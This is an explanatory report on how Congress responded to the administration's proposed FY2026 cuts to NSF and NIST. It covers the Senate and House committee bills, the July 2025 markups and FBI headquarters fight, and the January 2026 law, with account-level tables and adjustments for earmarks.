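# The Senate's response to the proposed 2026 budget cuts at NSF and NIST

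## What the administration asked Congress to cut

In May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) budget from $9.06 billion to $3.9 billion and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) budget from about $1.16 billion to $832 million. The request covered fiscal year (FY) 2026 (1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026). In July the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $9.0 billion for NSF. The law that followed in January 2026 gave NSF $8.75 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and kept NIST's laboratories near their 2025 level. The administration then asked for almost the same NSF cut for 2027.

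### The two agencies and their bill

NSF pays for research that other institutions carry out. Congress founded it in 1950 to support basic research and education in non-medical science and engineering. University researchers in the social sciences, mathematics and computer science especially depend on it, according to *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. NSF's budget has six accounts. Research and Related Activities (R&RA) is by far the largest, with $7.18 billion in 2025, and STEM Education (EDU) had $1.17 billion. The other four pay for large construction projects, administration, the inspector general and NSF's governing board.

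NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce and does much of its research in its own laboratories. It maintains the units of measurement that trade and manufacturing rely on, and it helps develop technical standards in fields such as cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI). Its main account, Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), funds the laboratories and standards work. A second account supports manufacturing programs, and a third funds construction.

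The annual Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS) appropriations bill funds both agencies. Each agency drafts a budget, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews and revises it (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, 2026). The president then sends the result to Congress as a request with no legal force. The House and Senate appropriations committees write their own bills, which members amend and vote on at a meeting called a markup. Each committee also issues a report that explains the amounts and gives the agencies directions. The two chambers must then agree on one text for the president to sign. If they miss the 1 October deadline, they can pass a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies, usually at the previous year's rate.

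Republicans held both chambers in 2025, but a spending bill needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so it needed some Democratic votes (AIP, *The Week of June 2, 2025*, 2025). Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Patty Murray, a Washington State Democrat, was vice chair. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, chaired the subcommittee that writes the CJS bill, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was its senior Democrat.

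The Consortium of Social Science Associations' *Analysis of the Trump Administration's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) called a president's request "a largely symbolic policy document". NSF's history supports that view. Congress gave the agency more than the administration requested in all four budgets of Trump's first term, 2018 to 2021, according to the tables in NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025). But the 2026 request was 57% below the previous year's appropriation, while none of those four requests was more than 13% below.

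### The NSF request

OMB sent Congress an outline of the budget on 2 May 2025, and NSF published its detailed request on 30 May. The request would have cut funding for every research directorate, NSF's term for its main divisions, by at least two-fifths. NSF measured the cuts against 2024 funding because it had no final breakdown for 2025.

| NSF directorate | FY2024 ($ million) | FY2026 request ($ million) | Change |
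|---|---|---|---|
| Geosciences, including polar programs | 1,577.1 | 873.6 | −44.6% |
| Mathematical and Physical Sciences | 1,554.2 | 515.3 | −66.8% |
| STEM Education | 1,154.3 | 288.4 | −75.0% |
| Computer and Information Science and Engineering | 989.4 | 346.3 | −65.0% |
| Biological Sciences | 789.6 | 224.9 | −71.5% |
| Engineering | 740.8 | 185.2 | −75.0% |
| Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships | 617.9 | 350.0 | −43.4% |
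| Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences | 290.3 | 94.0 | −67.6% |

Within some directorates, the proposed changes varied widely. Geosciences faced a relatively small overall cut only because polar programs, with their expensive Antarctic stations, would have lost 11%; the rest of the directorate would have lost 63%. In biology, NSF planned to cut environmental biology, the study of whole organisms, and molecular and cellular biology by around 90% each, while a smaller program for emerging fields would have grown by 39%.

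AI and quantum information science were the exceptions. NSF asked for $655.2 million for AI, about 3% more than in 2024, and $231.2 million for quantum research, almost exactly the 2024 amount. Both totals span several directorates. The AI total exceeded the entire request for the computing directorate, so at least $309 million of it would have come from other parts of a much smaller agency. NSF also named biotechnology, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors as key areas, but the Congressional Research Service calculated that the request would cut them by 30%, 65% and 54%, respectively.

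NSF estimated that the number of people directly involved in its programs would fall from 330,100 to 90,000. Just over half of the 330,100 were schoolteachers and pupils. NSF expected the number of graduate students it supported to fall from 41,500 to 12,400, and the number of postdoctoral researchers from 5,500 to 1,000.

Applicants would also have had a much smaller chance of winning a grant. AIP reported an expected success rate of 7%, down from 26% in 2024, which covers all competitive awards, including fellowships, equipment grants and conferences. *FY 2026 Budget Request Includes Deep Cuts for Federal Research Agencies* (2025), by the American Educational Research Association, gives a rate of 6% for research grants alone, down from 24%. NSF expected to make about 2,300 competitive awards, down from 9,600. At a 7% success rate, that implies about 33,000 proposals, compared with 37,000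 in 2024, so NSF assumed that most researchers would keep applying.

NSF proposed to run only one of the two sites of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO). It planned to cut its support for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, to about 60% of the existing level. NSF said it could not afford two multibillion-dollar telescopes, so it advanced the proposed Giant Magellan Telescope to final design and did not advance the rival Thirty Meter Telescope. Only the construction account would have grown, to $251 million, including $201 million for a supercomputing center at the University of Texas at Austin.

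The administration also wanted to fold the education account into R&RA, which would have been the first change to NSF's accounts since 2003. Congress generally sets NSF's funding account by account and leaves NSF to divide R&RA among the directorates, so the merger would have given the agency much more freedom to move money out of education. AERA put the cut to R&RA at 54.3% without adjusting for the merger, comparing a 2026 amount that includes education with a 2025 amount that excludes it. The cut is 60.8% if both amounts include education and 58.4% if neither does.

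### Why the cut appears as both 57% and 56%

The request would have cut $5,157 million, or 56.9%, from the $9,060 million that Congress enacted for 2025. AIP's *The Week of May 5, 2025* (2025) and Agarwal's *White House Proposes Steep Cuts to Science and Education Funding*, an article for the Association of American Universities (AAU), both put the cut at 56%. The difference probably comes from $234 million of construction money that Trump withheld.

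Congress had funded NSF for 2025 through a full-year continuing resolution, which Trump signed on 15 March 2025 and which repeated the 2024 amounts. It had labeled the $234 million for construction as emergency spending. Under the resolution, such money becomes available only if the president also designates "all such amounts" as an emergency requirement, which seems to mean he must designate all of it or none. On 24 March, however, OMB designated only $1.441 billion of the $2 billion of emergency money in the CJS accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). The rest included NSF's construction money, which Trump said Congress had "improperly designated."

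NSF's *National Science Foundation Summary Table* accordingly has no construction money for 2025 and a total of $8,826 million. The two calculations are:

- (9,060.00 − 3,903.15) ÷ 9,060.00 = 56.9%
- (8,826.00 − 3,903.15) ÷ 8,826.00 = 55.8%

They round to 57% and 56%. Agarwal doesn't show the calculation, and dropping the decimal from 56.9 would also give 56, so the explanation fits but isn't certain.

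The enacted $9.06 billion is the better baseline for judging Congress, because it is what Congress had decided to spend. The lower total, which excludes the $234 million the administration tried to withhold, is closer to what NSF could use in 2025. AIP's budget tracker (2026) kept that money in the 2025 total while the dispute remained unsettled. The choice of baseline also determines whether the construction request was a 7% increase or new money for an account that had none in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's study of federal research funding puts the proposed cut at 55%, counting only the part of NSF's budget that OMB classifies as research and development.

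### The NIST request

The size of the proposed cut to NIST depends even more on the year used for comparison. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes a decrease of about $628 million, or 43%, from 2024. NIST's 2024 budget included $303 million in earmarks, money that members of Congress direct to named local projects. The continuing resolution had already removed the earmarks for 2025. The request was $325 million, or 28%, below the 2025 total in NIST's slide presentation *Budget Updates and Discussion*.

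| NIST account ($ million) | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 request | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific and Technical Research and Services | 1,080.0 | 857.2 | 707.2 | −150.0 |
| Industrial Technology Services | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | −175.0 |
| Construction of Research Facilities | 168.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 0 |
| Total | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 832.0 | −325.0 |

The administration asked Congress to cut $325 million from NIST. Of that, $175 million was the entire federal budget of the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advises small and medium-sized manufacturers. The other $150 million would have come from Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS): $125.5 million from the laboratories, $20.7 million from standards coordination and special programs, and $3.8 million from computing and business systems.

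NIST proposed to end two programs outright, its greenhouse gas measurements and the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program, which is known for a national quality award. For a longer list of laboratory programs it wrote that it would "reduce or eliminate" them, without saying which fate awaited which:

- in manufacturing and materials: systems integration for manufacturing, environmental metrology, data informatics, computational chemistry and materials science, magnetic materials, nanomaterials and nanoscale sensors;
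- in fundamental measurement: atomic spectroscopy, firearm forensics, biophysics and health science;
- in communications and data: smart manufacturing systems, networks and services, smart infrastructure, and standards and testing for health information technology.

NIST also planned to scale back the operation and development of instruments at its neutron research center. The plan would have eliminated 680 positions across the agency, some of them already vacant. NIST expected to spend less on cybersecurity because of the staff it had lost in 2025, although cybersecurity was not on any list of programs to end. The slide presentation put the agency's overall staff reduction at about 420.

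### Reasons and objections

The administration proposed some of the cuts because of the subjects being studied. Hiar (2025) reported for E&E News, in *Trump proposes smallest National Science Foundation budget in decades*, that the White House wanted to end NSF's work on climate change, clean energy and "woke social, behavioral and economic sciences". Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the White House also listed "low priority areas of science", which it did not specify. NSF cited "a constrained fiscal environment" and said it would favor research that complements private investment and promises economic growth. NIST described its cuts as a way to meet its legal obligations at the lowest cost while investing in AI and quantum science, although it asked for no increase in any program.

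The objections to particular subjects explain some of the deepest proposed cuts. The consultancy Lewis-Burke Associates (2025) found cuts of 99% to NSF's clean energy technology program and 97% to its climate change research program. But the objections explain little of the rest. NSF's entire social science directorate had a budget of $290 million, so closing it would have made up less than 6% of the total cut. The directorate for mathematics, physics, chemistry, materials and astronomy would have lost more than $1 billion.

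Fiscal restraint is a broader explanation, but the administration did not apply it evenly. The Congressional Research Service calculated that total federal research and development funding would have fallen by 6%, while the Defense Department's R&D funding would have risen by 23%, which depended on money from a separate bill. The priority given to AI is also hard to reconcile with some of NSF's other choices. NSF described AI research as drawing on mathematics, psychology, economics and linguistics, yet it planned to cut its mathematics division by 75% and its behavioral and cognitive sciences division by 77%.

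Research organizations and former agency leaders protested as soon as the outline appeared. AAU said that the budget would "destroy America's longstanding role as the global leader in science and innovation". Felice Levine, AERA's executive director, warned of the loss of data that inform public policy and of harm to graduate students and early-career scholars. Both groups represent people who depend on federal research money, so their opposition was to be expected. Levine's warning about young researchers is consistent with NSF's own estimate that it would support 70% fewer graduate students and 82% fewer postdocs. Lewis-Burke noted that many of the threatened NSF programs had strong bipartisan support in Congress, but it considered the outcome uncertain because members were under pressure to follow the president's priorities.

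## The Senate committee's bill of July 2025

In its first decision on the request, in July 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $9.0 billion for NSF, $60 million less than in 2025, and proposed keeping funding for NIST's laboratories at the 2025 level. Senators from both parties supported those amounts, but the bill nearly failed because it also funds the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and members disagreed about where the FBI should have its headquarters.

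### The markups of 10 and 17 July

The CJS subcommittee seems not to have marked up the bill before the full committee did. Hill Heat's *Senate Appropriations Committee* (2025), a calendar entry, lists budget hearings on 4 and 25 June and the full committee's markup on 10 July. The committee's report on the bill records only the full committee's vote. The equivalent House subcommittee approved its version on 15 July.

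The FBI dispute began in 2023, when the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, chose Greenbelt, Maryland, for a new headquarters. The Trump administration wanted to move the FBI into the Ronald Reagan Building in downtown Washington instead. On 10 July Van Hollen, whose state would have lost the project, proposed an amendment to bar spending on any site except Greenbelt. The committee had 15 Republicans and 14 Democrats, and it adopted the amendment 15-14 because Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, voted with the Democrats, according to Roll Call's *FBI headquarters fight stymies spending bill in Senate* (2025).

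Van Hollen argued that the vote was about who controls money Congress has set aside, saying "FBI building today, projects in any other state tomorrow". Markwayne Mullin, an Oklahoma Republican, replied that Congress should not "micromanage" the FBI's plans. Collins offered to arrange a briefing from the FBI director if Van Hollen withdrew the amendment, but he declined, according to States Newsroom's *Spending bill stalls in US Senate amid fight over Maryland* (2025).

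Axios reported that the first tally on the bill as a whole was 21-6 in favor. The committee had only 15 Republicans, so at least six Democrats must have voted for it. Collins then gave Moran and Van Hollen a few hours to find a compromise on the FBI. When they failed, several Republicans changed their votes to no. John Hoeven of North Dakota said that Republicans supported the move to the Reagan Building and could not vote for a bill that prevented it. Some members switched more than once, and Murkowski spoke of "total confusion". Collins recessed the committee without a final result.

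The committee returned to the bill on 17 July. Moran proposed removing Van Hollen's amendment, and the committee agreed, 15-14. That tally matches the party split, which suggests Murkowski had rejoined the other Republicans. The committee then approved the bill 19-10. The Senate Appropriations Committee's report on the bill, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), lists the names. All 15 Republicans voted yes, as did Democrats Jeanne Shaheen, Chris Coons, Martin Heinrich and Jon Ossoff. The ten Democrats who voted no included Murray and Van Hollen, the party's senior members on the full committee and the subcommittee.

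Those ten votes were largely about the FBI building rather than the funding levels. In *Van Hollen Statement on Committee Passage of Commerce, Justice, Science*, Van Hollen praised the amounts for science and said he could not support the bill because Republicans had reversed his amendment. The evidence about the other nine is less direct, but at least two Democrats who had voted yes in the first tally voted no a week later, after the committee had dropped the Greenbelt provision. A year earlier, the committee had approved its CJS bill 26-3, according to the Office of Senator Patty Murray's *Senate Appropriations Committee Approves Commerce-Justice-Science, Interior-Environment, State and Foreign Operations*.

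Democrats were also angry that week about a rescissions bill the Senate had just passed, which cancelled money Congress had already approved for foreign aid and public broadcasting. But Bloomberg Government's *Senators Advance Funding Bills Despite FBI Headquarters Rift* (2025) reported that the committee approved its military construction and veterans bill 26-3 at the same meeting on 17 July. That anger would have applied to both bills, so it can't explain most of the gap between their votes.

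Senators also disagreed about NSF grants that the administration had already canceled. On 10 July the committee rejected an amendment to reverse the cancellations; the Space Foundation's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Markup* (2025) attributes the amendment to Shaheen. A week later Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, offered a revised version with a longer list of exceptions, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. It failed 14-15. Collins told Baldwin that she shared her concerns about "the apparent arbitrary nature of these grant terminations", and several Republicans promised to keep working on the amendment and bring it to the Senate floor, as Agarwal reported in *House and Senate Begin Shaping Science Agency Budgets for Next Fiscal Year*. The committee thus proposed giving NSF nearly as much money as before but declined to reverse the administration's cancellation of grants from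 earlier budgets.

### What NSF would have received

The committee's bill, S. 2354, kept NSF's six accounts separate and so did not adopt the administration's plan to fold education into R&RA.

| NSF account ($ million) | 2025 enacted | Senate bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and Related Activities | 7,176.5 | 7,176.5 | 0 |
| STEM Education | 1,172.0 | 1,000.0 | −172.0 |
| Major research equipment and construction | 234.0 | 350.0 | +116.0 |
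| Agency operations and award management | 448.0 | 444.0 | −4.0 |
| Inspector general | 24.4 | 24.4 | 0 |
| National Science Board | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Total | 9,060.0 | 9,000.0 | −60.0 |

The committee cut NSF's total budget by 0.7% and its education funding by almost 15%. It also increased construction funding by half, which offset most of the education cut. Education still received more than three times the $288 million that the administration had requested.

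*Where Congress is Splitting from Trump on Science Funding*, an article for AIP (Zhang, 2025), described the bill's $9.0 billion for NSF as a slight cut from what Congress had enacted but a slight increase over what remained after Trump withheld $234 million of construction money in 2025. The increase is $174 million, or 2%, and all of it comes from construction. The other five accounts together would have lost $176 million, and funding for research grants would not have grown by either comparison.

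The committee also made the full $350 million for construction a regular appropriation instead of emergency funding, so Trump could not have withheld it the way he did in 2025.

The Senate Appropriations Committee openly contradicted the administration on some individual projects. It wrote that it "rejects the proposal to close one LIGO detector", directed NSF to operate both and set a funding minimum of $49 million. It said a closure would "completely undermine" gravitational-wave observations that had won a Nobel Prize.

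The committee also overrode other parts of the administration's request without explicitly saying so. It told NSF to advance the Thirty Meter Telescope to final design alongside the Giant Magellan Telescope, but "at no cost to the Federal Government". This kept the Thirty Meter Telescope in contention but did not resolve how NSF would pay for both. The committee set a minimum equal to 2024 funding for the social science directorate, which the administration wanted to cut by two-thirds. It also provided $285 million for graduate research fellowships, which it considered enough for 2,000 new fellows.

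The committee reduced NSF's education account as a whole but gave some protection to programs in it that take account of race or gender. Zhang reported that NSF had reviewed its programs under Trump's order against diversity initiatives and said it would continue such programs if Congress prioritized them in appropriations language. The committee therefore listed many of them with amounts, including $49.5 million for the Louis Stokes Alliances for Minority Participation and $36.5 million for undergraduate programs at historically Black colleges.

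Most of these instructions appear in the committee's report. Agencies usually follow such reports, but only the bill's text would have the force of law if enacted. The LIGO minimum was therefore weaker than the $7,176.5 million for R&RA, which the committee wrote into the bill.

### How much of NIST's increase was real

The committee recommended $1,604.5 million for NIST, $447.6 million (39%) more than in 2025, whereas the administration wanted to shrink the agency by 28%. Most of the increase would have gone to other institutions rather than to NIST itself.

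Two accounts made up the full $447.6 million increase. STRS, the laboratory account, rose by $149.5 million, and construction rose by $298.1 million. Industrial Technology Services, which includes the manufacturing centers, stayed the same.

The second step is to subtract the earmarks, whose totals appear in the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *S. 2354* (2025). The 2025 amounts need no such adjustment because Congress dropped NIST's earmarks that year.

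| NIST account ($ million) | 2025 | Senate bill | Earmarks in the bill | Bill without earmarks | Change from 2025 without earmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific and Technical Research and Services | 857.2 | 1,006.6 | 149.5 | 857.2 | 0 |
| Industrial Technology Services | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0 | 212.0 | 0 |
| Construction of Research Facilities | 87.8 | 385.9 | 257.9 | 128.0 | +40.2 |
| Total | 1,156.9 | 1,604.5 | 407.4 | 1,197.2 | +40.2 |

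Subtracting the $149.469 million in earmarks from the bill's $1,006.628 million for STRS leaves $857.159 million, exactly the 2025 amount. The committee evidently started from the previous year's budget and added the earmarks. Across the agency, earmarks account for 91% of the increase. The rest is $40.2 million for construction and repairs at NIST's facilities. Without earmarks, the agency's increase is 3.5% rather than 39%.

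NIST would have passed the earmarks on to universities, colleges and nonprofit organizations chosen by senators. Collins obtained $6.2 million for a computing hub in Waterville, Maine. Van Hollen and Angela Alsobrooks, the other Maryland senator, obtained $3 million for a medical research center in Baltimore, and John Boozman, an Arkansas Republican, obtained $3.5 million for an electronics center in Fayetteville. The bill prohibited NIST from moving the STRS earmarks to other purposes, so the agency could not have used them to save a laboratory program from cuts. Earmarks also gave members of both parties a reason to want the bill to pass, although several Democrats who had obtained them, including Van Hollen, voted against it.

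The committee held STRS funding level, excluding earmarks, by restoring the $150 million for NIST itself that the administration wanted to cut. The bill also included a separate $149.5 million in earmarks for outside projects, which brought its STRS total to $299 million above the request.

The committee did not say which laboratory programs NIST should keep with the restored money, and Zhang noted that neither chamber's report commented on NIST's plans to reduce or eliminate some of them. The Senate committee protected a few programs indirectly by providing the 2024 amount for greenhouse gas measurements, which NIST had proposed to end, and for forensic science, where NIST had proposed to reduce or eliminate work on firearms. It set no amounts for atomic spectroscopy or biophysics, so NIST could have reduced those two programs even if Congress had enacted all the funding in the bill.

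The committee gave the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership much firmer protection. The administration had wanted to end the program, but the committee kept its full $175 million and required the Secretary of Commerce, in the text of the bill, to renew the agreements with eligible centers in every state and Puerto Rico. The committee's report added that NIST could not use the money even to plan for fewer centers. Unlike any laboratory program, the partnership had a center in every senator's state, which may help explain the difference.

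### How the two parties described the bill

Moran presented the bill as routine. He called the $60 million reduction at NSF a "minimal cut", Axios reported, and said the bill was "as close to being normal" as anything the committee would produce. He told the committee on 17 July that he wanted a bill that could win 60 votes on the Senate floor, which gave him a practical reason to avoid a partisan one, according to the Space Foundation's *Full Committee Markup of Military Construction, Veterans Affairs* (2025).

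At the first markup, Van Hollen sounded much like Moran and spoke of "smart and targeted investments" in science. After the second, he wrote that the committee had rejected "the reckless, meat ax cuts proposed in the Trump budget". Murray emphasized the powers of Congress more than particular amounts. On 10 July she described the committee as a counterweight to executive overreach, and a week later warned that further rescissions would make bipartisan spending bills harder to pass.

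Collins justified the research money by pointing to competition with China, and Moran praised the bill's "targeted reductions in spending". Both statements appear in the Republican press release, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Committee Approves FY 2026 Commerce, Justice, and Science Appropriations Bill* (2025). The release describes the $9 billion for NSF as a way "to maintain U.S. leadership in scientific research and discovery" and never mentions the president's request.

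Democrats described the same $9 billion as a defeat for Trump. Their version, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary*, opens by announcing that the legislation "rejects President Trump's steep proposed cuts" and later calls the NSF request "ludicrous". It is more informative than the Republican release because it tells readers what the administration had asked for. It is also less careful:

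- Democrats wrote that Trump wanted to eliminate NSF's education programs. He had asked Congress to abolish the separate account and cut its funding by three-quarters.
- They did not mention that the committee itself had cut education by $172 million. The Republican release left this out too.
- They credited the bill with $1 billion for NIST research, which includes the earmarks, but with only $40 million more for NIST's facilities, which excludes them.
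- They predicted more than 10,000 new competitive NSF awards. NSF had made about 9,600 in 2024 with slightly more money, and the summary does not explain the higher number.

The votes are better evidence than the press releases of what each party would accept. Every Republican on the committee voted to give NSF 2.3 times what the president had requested, so resistance to the cut extended beyond a few dissenters such as Murkowski. Democrats had helped set those amounts, and even Van Hollen defended them after voting no. Republicans were much less willing to block actions that the administration had already taken, as the votes on the FBI headquarters and the canceled grants showed.

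The difference in language suggests that Republicans wanted to reject the president's cuts without presenting the vote as a rebuke to him. The committee's report, which Moran submitted, partly fits that approach. It openly rejects the LIGO closure, but the table at the end compares the bill only with 2025, not with the president's request.

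## From two competing bills to the law of January 2026

The House Appropriations Committee approved its CJS bill in September 2025, with $7.0 billion for NSF. That was $2 billion less than the Senate committee had proposed but $3.1 billion more than the president had requested. The negotiators who merged the two bills settled much closer to the Senate's amount for NSF. They gave NIST more than either committee had proposed, but almost all of its increase was earmarks.

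### The House bill

The full House committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 28 on 10 September, according to fedbudgetguy's online budget tracker, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. *FY26 Appropriations*, an article by the budget forecasting service Federal Budget IQ, notes that the bill, unlike the Senate's, lacked bipartisan support in committee.

The House committee's bill would have cut NSF's funding by 22.7% from its 2025 level. The Congressional Research Service found that the committee adopted the president's figure for most NSF accounts. However, the committee gave Research and Related Activities (R&RA) $6,373 million, almost twice the request.

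The House committee also agreed to abolish the separate education account and fold what remained of it into R&RA, which makes the cut to research look smaller than it was. R&RA would have fallen by 11%, but it would also have had to fund education. Compared with the $8,348.5 million that the two accounts together received in 2025, the cut would have been 24%.

House Republicans explained their bill in general terms. The House Appropriations Committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2026 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2025), says the bill "right-sizes" federal agencies and returns them to "their core missions". It emphasizes fighting fentanyl and funding state and local police. In its report on the bill, the committee told NSF to prioritize research that serves national security, including AI and quantum computing.

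Those aims help explain how the House bill divided the money. It would have spent $2,190 million less than in 2025 across all the agencies it covers, and NSF alone would have lost $2,060 million. NASA would have kept its total budget, with about $2 billion shifted into human exploration, and the Justice Department would have gained $408 million. House Republicans were therefore taking almost the whole reduction from NSF rather than restraining every agency equally.

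They appeared to treat NIST better. Its total would have risen by 10.6% to $1,279.8 million, and the manufacturing centers that the president wanted to close would have kept their $175 million. The entire increase was in STRS, an account that can also contain earmarks.

### From the shutdown to the signing

Neither committee's bill had passed its chamber when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2025. Congress had not passed a stopgap either, so much of the government closed for 43 days, the longest shutdown in US history. The dispute was about health insurance rather than science. Most Senate Democrats would not vote for a stopgap unless it extended expiring subsidies for Affordable Care Act insurance, and Republicans wanted to reopen the government before discussing the subsidies. The shutdown ended on 12 November with a continuing resolution that funded NSF, NIST and many other agencies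 until 30 January 2026.

Appropriators negotiated through December and released an agreed text on 5 January. They had combined the CJS bill with two others, one for energy and water projects and one for the Interior Department and environmental agencies, into a package, H.R. 6938. On 7 January the White House issued a statement supporting the package.

Some House Democrats were reluctant to fund an administration that they accused of ignoring Congress's spending decisions. Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, replied in the floor debate on 8 January that the only alternatives were a permanent shutdown or endless stopgaps, and that stopgaps leave more decisions to the administration. "The more ambiguity we afford them, the more they will exploit it," she said (Congressional Record, 2026). NSF's experience in 2025 gives her argument some support,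 because that year's full-year stopgap contained the emergency designation that Trump used to withhold construction money.

Hal Rogers, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House CJS subcommittee, defended the same bill as reinforcing "President Trump's bold agenda" on trade and drug trafficking. He mentioned innovation and space exploration but not NSF. Grace Meng of New York, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called it a "responsible compromise" and said that it "resoundingly rejects" efforts to cut basic research and science education. She was right about NSF's research account, but Congress cut the agency's education funding by a fifth.

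The House passed the package that day by 397 votes to 28, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15 on 15 January. Both margins were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so Trump would have had little chance of stopping the bill. He signed it on 23 January, according to U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-74* (2026).

Some accounts give 3 February instead. That date appears to belong to another package, H.R. 7148, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lists separately as Public Law 119-75 on its page *FY 2026 Appropriations*. The package funded NIH and other agencies, and passed later because of a dispute over the Department of Homeland Security.

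House Republicans presented the outcome as a success for the president. In *Advancing American Strength*, a House Appropriations Committee press release on the signing, the committee's chairman, Tom Cole of Oklahoma, credited Trump's support and promised "real savings". He had argued for the research money on 5 January, saying that the agreement would help the country "counter China's increasing investments in basic research". Collins had made a similar argument for the Senate bill in July.

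### What NSF and NIST received

Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars and include earmarks. The president and the House committee would have paid for the remaining education programs out of R&RA.

| Account | Request | House bill | Senate bill | Final law | 2025 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NSF total** | 3,903.2 | 7,000.0 | 9,000.0 | 8,750.0 | 9,060.0 |
| Research and Related Activities | 3,276.2 | 6,373.0 | 7,176.5 | 7,176.5 | 7,176.5 |
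| STEM Education | 0 | 0 | 1,000.0 | 938.3 | 1,172.0 |
| Major research equipment and construction | 251.0 | 251.0 | 350.0 | 251.0 | 234.0 |
| Agency operations | 355.0 | 355.0 | 444.0 | 355.0 | 448.0 |
| Inspector general | 18.0 | 18.0 | 24.4 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| National Science Board | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| **NIST total** | 831.9 | 1,279.8 | 1,604.5 | 1,847.1 | 1,156.9 |
| Scientific and Technical Research and Services | 707.2 | 980.0 | 1,006.6 | 1,249.2 | 857.2 |
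| Industrial Technology Services | 37.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| Construction of Research Facilities | 87.8 | 87.8 | 385.9 | 385.9 | 87.8 |

NSF's total fell by $310 million, or 3.4%, from the enacted 2025 level. It fell by only $76 million, or 0.9%, from the $8,826 million that remained after Trump withheld the construction money. The final amount is $250 million below the Senate committee's figure and $1,750 million above the House committee's.

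The negotiators took the Senate's amount for R&RA, which kept research funding exactly level. They also kept education in its own account, as the Senate wanted, but gave it $62 million less than the Senate bill did and 20% less than it received in 2025. For construction and agency operations, they used the House figures, which were also the president's.

The operations account pays for NSF's staff and for running its grant competitions. Congress cut this account by 21% but left the research budget unchanged, so NSF has to award about as much research money as before with less money for administration.

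Construction was the only NSF account to grow. The money pays for upgrades in Antarctica, the supercomputing center in Texas and a group of mid-sized projects, according to *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (Zhang, 2026). The Congressional Research Service marks the 2025 construction money as emergency funding, but not the 2026 money. Trump therefore probably can't withhold the 2026 money by the method he used in 2025.

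*Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), by the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), mistakenly reports a 14% cut to R&RA because it compares a 2025 figure for research and education combined ($8,348.5 million) with a 2026 figure for research alone. The error doesn't affect COSSA's overall judgment that the outcome was "a significant win" for NSF, but COSSA represents researchers who rely on the agency's grants.

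NIST's total funding rose by 60%, to more than either chamber's bill provided, but Zhang reports that the total includes $663 million in earmarks for outside projects. Without these earmarks, NIST received about $1,184 million, 2.3% more than in 2025.

Even that small increase was for buildings. The Senate Appropriations Committee's Democratic summary of the final law lists $128 million for NIST's own construction, $40 million more than in 2025 and the same as in the Senate bill. The other $258 million in the construction account must be earmarks. Subtracting that from the $663 million in earmarks leaves about $405 million of earmarks in STRS, and so about $844 million for NIST's own laboratories and standards work. That is $13 million, or 1.5%, less than in 2025, which matches the cut to research funding that Zhang reports.

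The Democratic summary hides this decline. It says that the law provides $1.25 billion for research in fields such as AI and quantum science, but almost a third of that sum is earmarks.

NIST's total exceeded both bills because the final law had to fund projects from both chambers. The Senate bill contained $407 million in NIST earmarks. If all of those survived, the House supplied the other $256 million or so. If the House bill of September already contained the same House projects in STRS, only about $724 million of its $980 million would have gone to NIST itself. That would have been 15% below 2025 and close to the president's request of $707 million, even though the House total for NIST rose. This estimate depends on both assumptions, but it suggests that the Senate's position mattered more for NIST's laboratories than the totals indicate.

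The manufacturing centers did well under every version except the president's. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress kept their $175 million, barred NIST from reducing the number of active centers and required at least 85% of the money to go directly to them.

### Instructions that came with the money

In a joint explanatory statement, appropriators explained the final amounts and told agencies how to use the money. Section 4 of the act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives the statement its official role in allocating the funds.

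Directions in either of the two earlier committee reports still apply unless the statement overrides them, as COSSA explains. For example, an instruction to keep both LIGO detectors running did not have to be repeated in January to remain in effect. But an amount in the Senate report no longer applies if the statement gives a different one.

Directions from both chambers can therefore apply at the same time. The House report encouraged NSF to use its technology directorate to expand partnerships with companies. The Senate report warned that the directorate's success depends on basic research across all the sciences. NSF has to follow both reports, which leave the agency to decide how to balance them.

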